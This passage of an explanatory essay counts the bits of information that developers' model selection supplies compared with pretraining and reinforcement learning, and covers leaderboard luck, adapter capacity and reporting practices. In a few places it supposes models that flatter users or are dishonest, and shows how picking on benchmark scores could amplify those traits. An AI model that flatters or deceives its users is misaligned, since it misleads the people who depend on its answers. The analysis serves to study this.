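Having more classes also makes a test set harder to overfit. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, studied attacks that combine many guessed labellings, like the majority-vote attack on a yes-or-no test. A random guess is right half the time with two classes but only once in a thousand with ImageNet's 1,000. They prove that the number of scores an attacker needs for a given amount of overfitting grows at least in proportion to the number of classes. An attacker who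 already has a good model can reduce this difficulty by guessing only between its top two labels for each image. Even so, their best attack gained only about 3 points after 5,000 scores, and an honest researcher is unlikely to do anything so elaborate by accident. An exam with four options per question would get much less of this protection.

Researchers also mostly respond to clear improvements over the previous best, which is the habit the ladder is based on. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) finds a limit to how much this helps when a benchmark scores several criteria and users can weight them as they like. If the number of criteria is fixed, the test set only has to grow with the logarithm of the number of submissions. If the number of criteria also grows logarithmically, the test set may, in the worst case, have to grow with the square root of the number of submissions.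 For a million submissions, ignoring constants, the logarithm is about 14 and the square root is 1,000. Modern benchmarks that report dozens of scores may therefore wear out faster than ImageNet did.

### Which model is really first?

Even on a fresh test set, the wrong model can rank first. *The Leaderboard Lottery*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, resampled the prompts in data modelled on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models. The reported winner was truly the best model in 0 to 58% of cases. A reader would have to keep between 8 and 35 models to be 95% sure of including the best one.

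In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimate that luck inflated the top scores on 14 benchmarks by 0.09 to 3.86 points. One benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, had scores for 173 models on 500 programming tasks. Two models tied for first place with 79.2%, and the estimated inflation was 0.9 points. The top score rose 13 times during 2025, 7 times by less than 0.9 points. Xu and colleagues place 13 models in a leading tier, within which the benchmark can't reliably rank them.

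Picking one of 173 models takes 7.4 bits. Narrowing them to the leading 13 takes 3.7 of those bits, and the benchmark provides good evidence for that step. Choosing one of those 13 takes the other 3.7 bits, and luck plays a large part in that choice.

Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, checked 394 pairs of models with adjacent ranks on the Open LLM Leaderboard and found statistical support for the higher rank in only three. Variants from one company tend to make the same mistakes, so privately testing 27 of them, as Meta did on Chatbot Arena, may increase the lead needed to be convincing only as much as testing 5 to 19 independent variants would.

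All of this is consistent with the stable order of models on the new ImageNet images. Those models ranged from 21% to 83% accuracy on the old images, while neighbours on a current leaderboard may differ by a fraction of a point. A benchmark can therefore show a decade's progress clearly even if it provides little evidence about which current model is best.

If researchers copy a lucky winner instead of an equally good runner-up, they lose almost no quality, but they also copy the winner's other traits, including ones the benchmark never measured. Over many rounds those traits can drift, as gene variants do in a small population.

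### Selecting methods without overfitting

Overfitting means that a model does better on the test items than on new items of the same kind. A field can avoid overfitting completely and still select its methods very strongly. Suppose one method is better on ordinary photographs and another is better on sketches. Researchers compare them on photographs, choose the first and improve it for ten years. It still wins on new photographs, so there is no overfitting, but the choice of benchmark has determined which method the field uses.

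A larger test set reduces overfitting, which scales roughly like √(k/N) for a recipe of k bits and N test items and would vanish with unlimited items. Selection of methods would become stronger, because no comparisons would be wasted on noise. Recht and colleagues deliberately kept their new images as close as possible to the old ones, so their results are good evidence that the field got better at what ImageNet measures, but they can't show whether ImageNet measures the right thing.

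The choice of tasks can change which model ranks first. In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) took the scores of about 55 models on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language tasks, and recalculated the ranking for every possible subset of tasks. Six different models came first across the 70 possible subsets of four tasks. Whoever decides which four tasks are standard could therefore supply up to 2.6 bits towards the choice of winner without looking at any test items.

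An early advantage can then reinforce itself. Dehghani and colleagues argue that a fashionable class of models attracts more follow-up research and tuning, which raises its scores further. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt (2025) lists a related standard criticism of benchmarks, that fixed test sets and metrics promote narrow research goals and stifle more creative work.

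Lark's 10 bits include none of this selection. They measure a choice among models that share an inherited architecture and a general way of training. If years of benchmark competition have favoured an unwanted trait in what these models share, all 16 versions in the company's sweep may have it, in which case picking the best one can't remove it.

Dehghani and colleagues ask how much progress researchers would have made if they had put the same time, computing power and talent into a different class of models. A fair answer would require tuning the neglected methods for as long as the popular ones, which nobody has done for most of them.

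## How much information do gradient updates put into a model?

Gradient updates can put billions of bits of information into a large language model, while the picks in the invented ledger supplied at most 14. That gap doesn't show that the outer loop is negligible, because most of the figures for training are upper limits, and most of the bits they count have little to do with how a model behaves.

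### Correct answers and pass-or-fail rewards

During pretraining, the model gives a probability to every possible next token, and the training program computes the loss from the probability of the actual next token. If that probability is p, the token supplies −log2 p bits. A token with a probability of one half supplies 1 bit, and a token with a probability of one in a hundred supplies about 6.6 bits.

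Reinforcement learning usually supplies much less. The model makes a complete attempt at a task, known as an episode, and a checker reports whether the attempt passed. If a share p of attempts pass, the report supplies on average the entropy of the pass rate:

H(p) = −p·log2 p − (1−p)·log2(1−p)

A pass-or-fail result supplies 1 bit on average when the pass rate is 0.5, and 0.08 bits when it is 0.01. At the lower rate, a pass supplies 6.6 bits, as much as a correct token that the model had given a probability of 0.01. But 99 attempts in 100 fail, and each predictable failure supplies only 0.014 bits.

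| Chance of being right | Bits from seeing the correct token | Average bits from a pass-or-fail report |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 0.47 |
| 0.01 | 6.6 | 0.08 |
| 0.00001 | 16.6 | 0.00018 |

The last row describes an untrained model that guesses one token out of 100,000.

On average, the correct token carries at least as much information as a reward that reports whether the model's guess was right, because anyone who sees the token can work out the reward. The formulas seem to show the opposite when the model gives its guess a probability above one half. At 0.9, they give 0.15 bits for the token and 0.47 for the reward, but the 0.15 covers only the cases where the guess was right, while the 0.47 averages over both outcomes.

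A model that never passes gets no information from the checker. Reinforcement learning therefore depends on pretraining to raise the pass rate first, and it works best on tasks that the model passes about half the time. A program that learns a game by playing against a copy of itself stays near that rate automatically.

### Bits per episode

In Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), Schulman and colleagues at that AI company explain why a bigger model doesn't get more out of each reward. They consider policy gradient methods, the usual kind of reinforcement learning for language models. For each episode, the update to the weights is a product:

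update = S × A

S is the direction that would make the model more likely to produce that episode. A is the advantage, which is the episode's reward minus the average reward for the same problem. S depends only on the model and the text it wrote, so the update can carry information about the developers' reward only through A. If A can take B different values, it carries at most log2 B bits, or roughly 1 bit for a pass-or-fail reward.

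One experiment used about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each. Each attempt gives at most one bit, so the limit is about 320,000 bits. If only a tenth of the attempts had passed, the limit would have been about 150,000 bits. DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 attempts per question. That makes about 5.3 million attempts, and at most the same number of bits. The one-bit limit may apply only to policy gradient methods. A model also trained to predict what it will observe could learn much more from each attempt.

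Reinforcement learning supplies even less information per token when tasks are long. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Ord compares how much information each token supplies in pretraining and in reinforcement learning. Specifying one token from a typical vocabulary takes about 16 bits, or 11 if token frequencies are known. A partly trained model can already predict much of the text, so each token supplies about 3 bits for most of pretraining. In reinforcement learning, a reasoning episode of more than 10,000 tokens supplies less than one ten-thousandth of a bit per token. For software tasks that take a person an hour and a half, Ord guesses that an episode uses a million tokens, so each token supplies less than a millionth of a bit.

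Partial credit could raise these figures, but probably not by much. A reward stored as a 32-bit number could in theory carry 32 bits, but Ord doubts a model could extract more than a few useful bits.

### How small can an update be?

If reinforcement learning supplies so few bits, a small update should have room for all of them. Developers can test this with an adapter, a small set of new weights that they train while leaving the original weights fixed. The most common kind, LoRA, adds the product of two thin matrices to each weight matrix W:

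W′ = W + γBA

Here γ is a fixed scale. The rank is the number of columns in B, which equals the number of rows in A. At rank 1, an adapter for an 8-billion-weight Llama model has about 3 million weights.

Thinking Machines compared adapters of different ranks with training all the weights, tuning the learning rate separately for each. In reinforcement learning on two sets of mathematics problems, rank-1 adapters reached the same peak accuracy as full training, within the noise. On a larger and harder set, adapters of different sizes learned at almost the same pace as the full model and developed similar backtracking and self-checking. In supervised training on example answers, low-rank adapters kept up at first and then fell behind, sooner when the rank was lower, as if they had run out of capacity. The bit counts predict this difference between reinforcement learning and supervised training.

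The experiment can't show how few bits are enough, though. At 2 bits per weight, a rank-1 adapter could hold about 6 million bits, nearly 20 times the 320,000 that the rewards could supply.

*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) shrank the update much further. Its adapter, TinyLoRA, combines a few fixed random matrices with the main directions of each original weight matrix. Training adjusts only the multipliers of the random matrices, and many layers can share the same multipliers. With 13 multipliers of 16 bits each, the whole update takes 208 bits.

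They trained a Qwen model with 7.6 billion weights on GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems. Reinforcement learning raised its accuracy from 76% to 91% with 13 multipliers and to 95% with 120. Supervised training reached only 83% and 84%. With 7,500 problems, four attempts at each and three passes, the rewards could have supplied up to 90,000 bits, yet at most 208 of them can have ended up in the smaller update. (They also tried seven learning rates at each size and kept the best. That pick supplied up to 2.8 bits, so here the outer loop isn't negligible even on a plain count.)

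Some of the improvement probably came from changes in how the answers were written. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues report that the same untrained model scores 88.2% on GSM8K in a different set-up. They suggest that the knowledge was already in the model and only its style had to change. For example, learning to write longer answers may take very few bits and help a lot. On a broader test, the average over six mathematics benchmarks rose from 40.3% to 50.1% with 13 multipliers, 53.2% with 196 and 55.2% when all the weights were trained. Llama models needed more multipliers, barely improving with fewer than five and reaching 85% on GSM8K with about 500. Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems, which would make Qwen unusually easy to adjust.

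A very short update, like a short recipe, can produce only a few possible models, so it also allows a guarantee against overfitting. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses TinyLoRA to get such a guarantee, with updates as small as a single number.

Adapters with more capacity can even perform worse. In *Structure Over Scale* (2026), a rank-1 adapter trained by reinforcement learning scored 79.3% on a hard mathematics set, while rank 64 scored 73.1% and ranks 128 and 256 collapsed to 4.7% and 2.3%. Each result is from a single run with one seed. Thinking Machines saw no such decline after tuning the learning rate for each rank, so the collapse may reflect unstable training more than the amount of information an adapter can hold.

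### How much the weights can hold

The weights may store less information than training supplies. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured storage by training small models on random tokens. Each sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained exactly 64 × 11 = 704 bits. One sequence doesn't help to predict another, so if a trained model can encode a sequence in 500 bits, it must have stored the other 204. The researchers added data until total storage stopped rising, at about 3.6 bits per weight. Doubling the precision of each weight from 16 bits to 32 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight.

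Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, used the same method and measured 3.95 bits per weight when they trained a whole small model and 2.0 to 3.4 when they trained adapters. An adapter's capacity depended on its size and on where they attached it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, estimated 2 bits per weight for facts that a model can use. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports 0.78 for random labels. These results differ by up to a factor of five, so storage per weight seems to depend heavily on the model and the data.

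At 3.6 bits per weight, a model with 8 billion weights could store about 29 billion bits, though this extrapolates from models hundreds of times smaller. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues mention a recent model of this size trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 1 to 3 bits per token, that text would contain 15 to 45 trillion bits, so the weights could have stored at most about one bit in every 500 to 1,600.

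This also weakens a check Ord makes on the figure of 3 bits per token. GPT-4 had roughly a trillion weights and 10 trillion training tokens. Ord counts about 30 bits of storage per weight, or 3 bits per token, and infers that the model kept much of the available information. At 3.6 bits per weight, GPT-4 would have had room for only about 0.36 bits per token.

Much of what the model didn't keep was not worth keeping. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, divide the information in a dataset into structure, which a learner with limited computing power can extract and reuse, and randomness, which it can't predict. Their simplest estimate of structure is the area between the loss curve and its final value. A model that sees random data never improves, so the area is zero, and the area also stays small if the data are so simple that the loss drops at once. For text,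 the loss falls roughly as a power of the number of training tokens D, and with unlimited computing power the area comes to

structure = β/(1−β) · D₀^β · D^(1−β)

where β = 0.285 and D₀ = 1.49 billion tokens are constants from a published fit. A trillion tokens then contain about 6 × 10^10 nats, or 90 billion bits, of structure. The unpredictable part is about 2.4 trillion bits, so structure makes up less than 4% of the total. Even that is probably too high, since the estimate usually comes out several times larger than a more rigorous one that Finzi and colleagues also use.

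Tan and colleagues measured what two kinds of training stored about particular examples. They trained the same adapter on 2,000 three-digit additions, once on the correct answers and once by reinforcement learning with eight attempts per problem. Accuracy rose from 77% to about 94% either way. To measure storage, they compared how well each adapter predicted its own training answers and unseen ones, then subtracted the gap they found for adapters trained on other additions. Supervised training had stored about 193 bits specific to its examples, and reinforcement learning about 57. The rewards from three passes could have supplied up to 48,000 bits. (The 57 bits leave out whatever the adapter learned about addition in general, so the two figures don't measure quite the same thing.)

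### The count in orders of magnitude

| Source of the bits | Bits | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer's picks** | | |
| Best of ten fully trained CIFAR-10 seeds, effect on real quality | 0.08 | Estimated from measurements |
| All picks in the invented ledger | 14 | Ceiling |
| Pattern of 20 successes in 700 automated experiments | 1.3 × 10^2 | Ceiling |
| **Reinforcement learning** | | |
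| Addition examples stored in an adapter | 57 | Measured |
| Update with 13 multipliers | 2.1 × 10^2 | Ceiling |
| 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each | 3.2 × 10^5 | Ceiling |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 5.3 × 10^6 | Ceiling |
| **Pretraining** | | |
| Storage in 8 billion weights | 2.9 × 10^10 | Extrapolated from measurements |
| Structure in a trillion tokens of text | 9 × 10^10 | Estimated from a fitted formula |
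| 15 trillion tokens of text | 1.5 to 4.5 × 10^13 | Ceiling |

The ceiling on bits from R1-Zero's rewards is about 400,000 times that of the invented ledger, and the ceiling for the pretraining text is up to 3 trillion times that of the ledger. The smaller figures in the table are a reason for caution about such ratios. Labeling one of ten seeds would take 3.3 bits, but choosing among them changed real quality by 0.08, and a 208-bit update produced most of the gain from a training run whose rewards could have carried 90,000 bits.

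### A direction for every weight

Part of the gap is real, because a gradient contains a direction for every weight, while picking a winner only identifies the best candidate. In a model with a billion weights, almost every random direction is nearly at right angles to the direction that lowers the loss fastest. For small steps, the best of 1,000 random nudges to the weights therefore lowers the loss only about 3.24/√(10^9), or one ten-thousandth, as much as a gradient step of the same length. By Thinking Machines' count, a full training step takes about three times as many arithmetic operations as scoring a model on the same data. The gradient step is therefore about 10,000 times as effective as the best of the 1,000 nudges, and uses less than 1% of the compute needed to score them all.

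Developers train every candidate in a sweep with gradient descent rather than searching by random nudges. Choosing one of the candidates then adds to what training has already put into the model.

The training program computes a gradient from the current weights and a batch of data, so the gradient can't add more information about the world than the batch contains. A batch of a million tokens at 3 bits each provides at most 3 million bits, even if the gradient has a billion numbers.

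In reinforcement learning, the model's own answer sets the direction of the update, and the reward only determines whether the update follows that direction or reverses it. Each reward is in effect a small choice, followed by an adjustment to the weights. Limiting the reward's information therefore doesn't limit how much the weights change or what they come to contain. Tan and colleagues show this with secrets planted in the training data. Supervised training stored 92% of the information in two-digit secrets, while reinforcement learning stored none because the model almost never produced them by chance. With the additions, the model often produced the right answer, and rewarding that answer could fix all of its digits in the weights. On a larger scale, a developer who chooses one of two models likewise supplies 1 bit but gets every difference between them.

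Some structure in a model doesn't come from outside data. Finzi and colleagues discuss AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. The rules fit in a few hundred bytes and the training algorithm is also short, but the trained network has tens of millions of weights. With unlimited computing power, a short program could work out perfect play from the rules alone. In their account, the information in AlphaZero's weights comes from computation, so counting the bits that flow into training would miss nearly all of it.

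### How much influence does a bit have?

Even if the ceilings in the table were exact, we couldn't use them to work out how much of a model's behaviour comes from training and how much from selection, because most pretraining bits record details of text, such as names, spelling, facts and the wording of particular pages. Few of those bits affect whether a model flatters its users or admits mistakes. A disposition like that may take very few bits to specify. If half of the models a recipe produces have it, one bit is enough to determine whether the released model does.

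A fairer comparison measures how far each process shifts the same trait. Suppose 2% of the possible models would flatter users after pretraining, and reinforcement learning raises this to 60%. The developer then trains eight variants and picks one by a score that always favours flattery, which raises the chance of flattery to 99.9%. Reinforcement learning has shifted the distribution of this trait by 2.4 bits, and the pick has shifted it by 0.7. Even if the rewards could carry up to 5 million bits and the pick only 3, their effects on flattery differ by a factor of about three.

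Bits also differ greatly in value when they all serve the same task. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, looked for the shortest program that would get a pretrained model to a given score. A program could contain a compressed prompt, compressed training examples or an adapter, all of which counted toward its length in bits. Without help, the largest Olmo 3 model got at most 29.6% on GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits raised this to 72.2%. One of about 1.2 million bits reached 78.4%, and much longer programs did little better. The first 4,358 bits therefore added at least 42 points, and the next 1.2 million added about 6.

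How much a few bits can improve a model depends on its earlier training. Vergara-Browne and colleagues needed about 5 million bits to bring the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3, before post-training, to its best score on GSM8K. After post-training, using more than 10,000 bits made little difference to the score. The post-training data included GSM8K's training problems, which may partly explain why so few bits were enough. These bit counts are the lengths of the shortest programs found so far, so the true requirements could be lower.

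This helps to explain why reinforcement learning works so well on so little information. It can noticeably improve a language model within a few dozen steps, which is hard to explain by bit counts alone. The reward measures success at the task itself, whereas predicting text helps with the task only incidentally. Rewards provide far fewer bits than text does, but nearly all of them are relevant to what the developer wants. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues describe how this useful information accumulates. Over many attempts, the features that help an answer pass correlate with the reward, while irrelevant features are as common in failures as in passes, so their effects cancel. A model that copies example answers can't tell in this way which features matter, so it has to learn them all.

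On this account, reinforcement learning succeeds when the wanted behaviour is only a few bits away from what the model already does, but it would be hopeless for learning a language from scratch. Midtraining on text that resembles the target tasks helps because it raises the pass rate and reduces the number of bits the rewards have to supply. Older game-playing programs had no pretraining, and some needed enormous amounts of play to master simple games.

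However, the advantage is narrow, because the rewards concern only the tasks that developers chose, while pretraining covers thousands of subjects that nobody had in mind. Ord suspects that, because of the shortage of bits, models trained by reward may become very strong on the chosen tasks without improving much elsewhere. Ord also warns against reading too much into the ratio, since the ceilings limit what a model could learn and don't measure what it does learn.

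In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning needed much more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar gain, so the same number of bits can have different amounts of influence depending on the method.

The outer loop also sets the objective and the data that the inner loop's gradients follow. A developer who compares two reward rules and keeps one supplies 1 bit of selection, and each of the next 5 million rewards then pushes the model towards whatever that rule favours. OpenAI's decision to add users' thumbs-up ratings to GPT-4o's rewards was a single yes-or-no choice, but it changed the direction of a great many gradient updates. Adding its 1 bit to the bits from those updates would record almost none of its effect.

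## What does a count of selection bits leave out?

### Rare compared with what?

The number of bits depends on the baseline. An image classifier that gets 90% of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images right has a rarity of about 1 bit relative to Picard's recipe, because about half of Picard's runs did at least that well. A network with random weights can only guess among the ten classes. If its guesses were independent, the chance of getting 9,000 right would be about 1 in 2^25,000, so the same classifier would have a rarity of about 25,000 bits relative to random weights. An untrained network's guesses aren't independent, so this figure shows only the scale. Relative to the faster recipe that averages 94%, the rarity is almost 0, because nearly every run does better.

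In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky builds this dependence into the definition by always stating the figure relative to a prior measure of the "unoptimized probabilities". The chess computer Deep Blue shows why the choice of baseline matters. Its programmers solved chess-playing once, by writing the program, but the program has to search afresh in every game. Similarly, a script that runs a 16-way sweep for each new model supplies up to 4 bits every time if the baseline is a random setting, but none if the baseline is the company's usual procedure, which includes the script.

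One commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagines two buttons, one that brings about the best possible world and one that delivers a taco. Both are equally easy to press, but the measure assigns far more optimization to the first. The commenter adds that a taco is easy to get in Berkeley and hard to get in a desert, so the default distribution has to reflect the surroundings, and that working out this distribution is most of the problem. Another commenter objects that no outcome would surprise someone who knew everything, so nothing would count as an optimizer to them. A defender replies that the surprise is measured assuming there is no optimizer, so knowing about the optimizer doesn't reduce it.

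These objections are serious for a general theory of optimization but matter less to a developer, who can sample the base distribution by training the recipe again. The developer still has to specify the recipe, though. Türkoğlu (2026), in *The novelty exposed*, suggests that reports on new language models should describe how their code differs from that of the most similar public model. For example, apart from an optional switch, Qwen3's attention code in Hugging Face's transformers library adds two lines to Llama's and changes two others. With Llama's architecture as the baseline, a count for Qwen3 would start from those four lines.

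### Rank without size

A count of selection bits leaves out how much the selection raises the score. Picking the best of ten seeds moves the distribution of scores by 2.0 bits, whatever the scores are, but in Jordan's experiments the apparent gain was 0.23 points for fully trained CIFAR-10 networks and 3.45 points for BERT-large. Yudkowsky's measure has the same limitation because it uses only the ranking of outcomes.

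The forum post *How to measure optimisation power* gives an extreme example. An AI might find a solution that is ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one but only a tiny bit better, and the post sees nothing to fear in such an AI. A reply defends the measure by arguing that the problem itself leaves little room for improvement. If half of all solutions already reach 99% of the maximum value, one bit of optimization is enough to get there, and another hundred bits can add at most 1%. This seems right, but it means that a bit count needs to be accompanied by a second number that measures how much the result improved.

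Another reply is that the measure doesn't account for how hard the calculation is. It is easy to set up two problems so that a random guess has the same chance of solving either, even though one (solving x + y = z for y) takes a single subtraction and the other (finding values that make a long logical formula true) may be intractable.

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel tried to build size into the measure. They wanted second place out of three to count for more when it is almost as good as first place than when it barely beats third. Their variant measures each outcome's value u above the worst outcome's value, weights it by the default probability p, and takes the share that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved:

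bits = −log2 [ Σ p(y)·(u(y) − u_worst) over outcomes y at least as good / the same sum over all outcomes ]

This doesn't do what they wanted. Second place out of three excludes only the worst outcome, which adds nothing to either sum, so it always gets 0 bits. First place can even get fewer bits when its lead is larger. If three equally likely models score 0, 9 and 10, the best gets log2(19/10) = 0.93 bits. If they score 0, 1 and 10, the best is much further ahead but gets only log2(11/10) = 0.14 bits. Ranking alone would give it log2 3 = 1.58 bits in both cases.

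They acknowledge another flaw, which is that adding an imaginary outcome with a terrible value and zero probability changes the answer. The result then depends on a model that nobody could have trained. They expect the addition to move the figure towards zero, but on this formula it moves the figure back towards the one based on rank. For example, with an imaginary model that scores −1,000, the best of 0, 1 and 10 gets 1.58 bits again.

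MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel also discuss a proposal by John Wentworth, which assigns shorter codes to more valuable outcomes, so that each extra unit of value saves one bit. Maximizing expected value is then the same as minimizing the expected length of the code. But the number of bits gained just equals the value gained, so a developer who recorded accuracy as a fraction instead of a percentage would divide the number of bits by 100. They left the search open, but a developer can avoid the problem now by reporting the bits and the points side by side.

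### What the bits select for

Suppose one company scores 1,024 models on a coding benchmark and releases the best, while a rival does the same with an honesty test. Both have used 10 bits of selection, but the two models may be very different.

How different depends on how the traits go together. Suppose coding skill and honesty both follow bell curves across the candidates. The best coder of 1,024 is on average about 3.25 standard deviations above the mean in coding. In honesty it is above the mean by 3.25 times the correlation between the two traits:

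| Correlation between coding and honesty | Average honesty of the best coder (standard deviations) | Chance that it falls in the range of the least honest 2.3% |
|---|---|---|
| +0.3 | +0.97 | 0.1% |
| 0 | 0 | 2.3% |
| −0.3 | −0.97 | 14% |

The pick moves the distribution of coding scores by 8.6 bits in every row. It moves the distribution of honesty scores by about 0.7 bits in the first and last rows and does not move it in the middle row. If the company instead picked the candidate with the highest average of the two scores, and the scores were uncorrelated, the winner among the same 1,024 candidates would be about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean on each score.

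The middle row depends on the bell-curve assumption. If dishonest models were concentrated among both the best and the worst coders, the correlation could still be zero, but the best coder would probably be dishonest.

The company could check by giving the honesty test to the losing candidates as well as the winner. When the true correlation is small, an estimate of it from n candidates has a standard error of about 1/√n. With 60 candidates the error is 0.13, small enough to detect a correlation of 0.3, but with eight it is 0.35, which is too large. If nobody can measure a trait yet, the company can run this check only by keeping the losers' weights until someone can.

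### Choices that nobody logs

An engineer starts 40 runs, glances at the loss curves after an hour and stops 24 of the runs. The log lists only the 16 that finished, so a count based on it gives 4 bits, while counting all 40 gives up to 5.3.

Omitting some candidates from the log changes the count only slightly, because the count depends on the logarithm of the number of candidates. If the log left out nine candidates in ten, the count for that choice would be only 3.3 bits too low. Leaving out whole rounds matters much more, because bits add up across rounds. If the engineer tries two ways of formatting the training data every day for 20 days, each time keeping the one whose outputs read better, those choices can supply up to 20 bits without appearing in any log.

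Informal impressions may also be the only basis for selecting on traits that the benchmarks miss. The team that said HH felt off was judging its tone, for which OpenAI had no release test. If the company had acted on that judgement, it would have selected against flattery, but a log of benchmark scores would not have shown this selection.

Published research has similar gaps. *Typed Decision Models* (2026), an audit of papers on a new class of models, found at least seven that made design, recipe, metric or threshold choices after evaluating the model. One paper on predicting video quality redesigned the model's input several times, which raised a correlation used to score the predictions from 0.576 to 0.797. Another added a headline metric after the original evaluation.

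A log also misses whatever selection went into inherited defaults. Türkoğlu looked at the 48 language-model architectures that joined the transformers library in 2025. In 39 of them, the code takes at least two of its three core blocks from another model, most often Llama. (Part of this reflects the library's policy of writing new models as edits of old ones.)

The public record also leaves out models that a company never releases. If a company finishes four models in a year and releases only the best, outsiders see one model and can't count the 2 bits of selection.

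Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, offer a way to estimate unreported trials. They tuned BiDAF, a model that answers questions about a passage, using random settings, and calculated the expected best score for each number of trials. BiDAF's developers had published a score without reporting their tuning, and matching it took 55 trials, or about 18 days on one graphics processor. The developers' tuning, whatever its mix of trials and intuition, was therefore equivalent to about 55 random trials, or up to 5.8 bits. For four models from another paper, the equivalents ranged from 2 to 20 trials. These four figures leave out the work of finding good settings to search near, because Dodge and colleagues searched near the models' public settings.

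### Tests that every model passes

A release test that every candidate passes supplies 0 bits of selection, whether the test is so easy that no model would ever fail it or so strict that engineers rebuilt the training recipe to satisfy it.

Suppose the company behind Lark refuses to release any model that reveals patients' names, so its engineers strip the names from the training letters, and all 20 candidates pass. If only a quarter of models would have passed without that precaution, the rule has shifted this trait by 2 bits, entirely by changing the training recipe. The company could estimate the effect by training a few small models on the original letters and testing them. OpenAI's decision to let behaviour problems block a launch could work the same way. If its engineers manage to make every later model pass, the rule will never lead to a rejection, and a count of rejections won't reflect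 its influence.

Removing a test to see what changes can also mislead. *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* describes a good Go player who doesn't know that the champion Shin Jinseo is ready to take over if the player blunders or disappears. Removing the player would improve the side's chances, but that doesn't mean the player was trying to lose. The example is an objection to definitions that compare the world with and without the supposed optimizer.

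Release tests can back each other up. Say a privacy benchmark and a legal review would each block a model that reveals names. Engineers who know about both will strip the names, and they would do the same if the company dropped either one. Removing one test at a time would therefore show no effect from either. To measure their combined effect, the company would have to remove both in an experiment that doesn't lead to a release.

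### When the test can't tell candidates apart

A company grades 64 models as poor, acceptable or good and picks one with the best grade. Labelling the winner takes 6 bits, but the grades can't supply that much selection. Suppose the recipe produces poor models half the time, acceptable ones 40% of the time and good ones 10% of the time. Dodge and colleagues use a formula that allows for ties. If V is the grade of one model, the chance that the best of n has grade v is

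P(best = v) = P(V ≤ v)^n − P(V < v)^n

If each of 64 models has a 10% chance of getting the top grade, the chance that at least one gets it is 1 − 0.9^64, or 99.9%. Picking the best model then shifts the distribution of results by 3.3 bits, compared with 4.6 bits if there were no ties.

Recording the number of ties fixes most of this. If 8 of the 64 models get the top grade, the test has narrowed 64 candidates to 8, which takes 3 bits. Choosing one of those 8 at random adds 3 more bits to the label without selecting for anything, but an engineer's preference may select for something, so it needs its own entry.

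A score with many possible values can also be coarser than it looks, because noise in the scoring can make nearby values, such as 52 and 53 out of 100, equivalent in practice. In *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a report on a Tamil language model, another language model judged whether the replies to 100 test items were usable. Four passes over the same replies found 57, 46, 49 and 52 usable, a standard deviation of about 4.7. Suppose a developer judges two models once each, and one would average 5 more usable replies than the other. If the judge's errors are independent, the worse model scores higher more than one time in five.

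### What a developer would have to write down

Nobody can recover the amount of selection from the finished model alone. Suppose an outsider retrains a company's recipe many times and finds that the released model's score is at the 99th percentile. By the usual 95% standard, that score would be unsurprising for the best of anywhere from 3 to about 370 candidates. The label length could therefore range from 1.6 to 8.5 bits, and only the company's records can narrow the range.

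Dodge and colleagues' checklist asks papers to report the number of trials, the range searched for each setting, the method for choosing which values to try and the criterion for selecting among the results. In a random sample of 50 papers from a 2018 conference on language research, 74% gave at least some of the best settings, but only 10% gave the number of trials and 8% the ranges. None reported every item on the checklist.

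Dodge and colleagues also want researchers to publish the expected best score for every number of trials up to the number they ran. These scores show how much the search achieved as well as how long it was. In one comparison, logistic regression did better than a neural network when each had fewer than ten trials, and the network did better with larger budgets. Their estimate is somewhat low because it allows the same trial to be drawn twice. For two trials that scored 70 and 80, it puts the expected best of two at 77.5. *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (2021) compares this estimate with an unbiased one, which would give 80.

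Later standards are less demanding on this point or cover something different. The conference checklist reproduced in *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) covers whether a paper specifies its hyperparameters and how the researchers chose them, but not how many they tried. The paper does give its number of generated candidates. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, includes questions about how many times a developer ran each evaluation, whether it tried major variations, and whether the report gives the most concerning score from any of them. Those questions cover selection among test results, and similar questions about selection among models would help a lot.

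Reports on large language models rarely include even basic information about repeated training runs. Of 40 reports that Türkoğlu examined, four mention more than one training run or give a spread across runs, and none of those four is among the 26 from 2024 onwards. (Language models extracted these figures, and no human has checked them.) Türkoğlu proposes seven reporting rules. Under one of them, developers would report several runs or disclose that they did only one, but none covers how many candidates they compared.

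To make a count checkable, a developer would have to record the following for each choice:

- the recipe that serves as the baseline, including its version
- every candidate that someone started, with the reason for stopping any run early
- the score that decided the choice, its value for each candidate and the number tied for first place
- the earlier results that the developer had seen when creating these candidates
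- any reason for the choice apart from the score
- each test that could have blocked the model, and the changes that engineers made to the recipe in order to pass it.

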